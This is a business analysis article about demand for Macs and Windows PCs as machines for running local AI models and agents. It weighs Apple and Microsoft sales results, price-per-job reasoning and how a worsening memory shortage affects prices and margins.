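Apple had done well with this kind of buyer before Microsoft's event. Doug Brooks, who manages Apple's chip products, described "incredible demand" for the Mac mini and Mac Studio as machines for running agents, according to MacRumors' *Apple Silicon Exec Explains Mac Mini AI Demand and On-Device Future* (2026). In August, Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum told CIO Dive that the M5 Ultra's memory let a desktop run models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that Nvidia and AMD had not caught up. Burke was probably thinking of small desktops, since Nvidia's much more expensive DGX Station has more memory than any Mac.

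Brooks has an obvious interest in saying this, but the empty shelves at some Apple stores support it. The empty shelves are weaker evidence that buyers wanted to stop paying for tokens. Many people who buy a Mac mini for an agent want a cheap, quiet computer that can stay on all night while the model runs in the cloud. The $899 model has only 16 GB of memory, so its owner may well be paying OpenAI or Anthropic for the difficult work. Microsoft could compete for those customers with any small Windows PC, without an Nvidia chip.

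### Sales since September

Neither company's latest results show how the new machines are selling. Microsoft's quarter ended on 30 September, a week before the event and more than two weeks before the first Surface Laptop Ultras were due to ship. Apple's ended on 26 September, so it includes only five days of sales of the new Mac mini and Mac Studio.

Microsoft's revenue from Windows licences and devices fell by 22 percent. Yicai attributes the fall partly to a comparison with 2025, when many companies were buying new PCs because Microsoft was ending support for Windows 10. PC makers and shops also still had too much stock, and demand for PCs was weak. Microsoft is therefore trying to sell very expensive computers in a poor market, though none of this is evidence against local AI.

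Apple sold more Macs in its 2026 financial year than in any earlier year. Its Mac revenue was higher in 2021, however, according to a corrected version of Snell's article quoted in *Apple's Q4 2026 Results* (Tsai, 2026). Apple attributed the growth mainly to the MacBook Pro and the cheap MacBook Neo. It did not credit the Mac mini, which fits AppleInsider's doubts about how much of the Mac's success comes from AI, but a shortage of Mac minis could also have kept their sales down.

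Evans lists the clothing company Gap and the auction house Christie's among the businesses running AI locally on Macs. Those names are useful to Apple's sales staff, but Apple did not say how many machines either company bought. The largest Mac order on the same list, 170,000 MacBook Neos that the Philippine education department is deploying, has no stated connection with AI.

### Memory prices

The memory shortage that raised the price of the cheapest Mac Studio is getting worse. Apple's chief executive, John Ternus, expected the company to pay more for memory in the final quarter of 2026 and still more after that, Snell reported. Apple has raised many of its prices but is still making less on each sale. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products and running its services, was 47.9 percent, and it forecast 45 to 46 percent for the holiday quarter.

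When prices rise, a machine takes longer to pay for itself. In the Surface example, the machine must run about 4,600 more jobs to recover each extra $100. Cloud companies also pay more for memory, as Microsoft does in its data centres, but they can spread the cost over many customers. So far the memory shortage has not stopped Microsoft from cutting the price of its small coding model.

The shortage may do more harm at the cheap end of the market. IDC (2026) warned in March that PC makers were moving towards more expensive models or reducing specifications to keep prices down. If cheap PCs come with less memory, local AI will spread across Microsoft's huge share of business computers more slowly than the company would like.

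Apple is struggling to make enough Macs. Its operations chief, Sabih Khan, expected them to remain in short supply through the holiday quarter. That gives Microsoft and its partners a chance to sell to companies that cannot get a Mac, though RTX Spark PCs with 128 GB depend on the same scarce memory.
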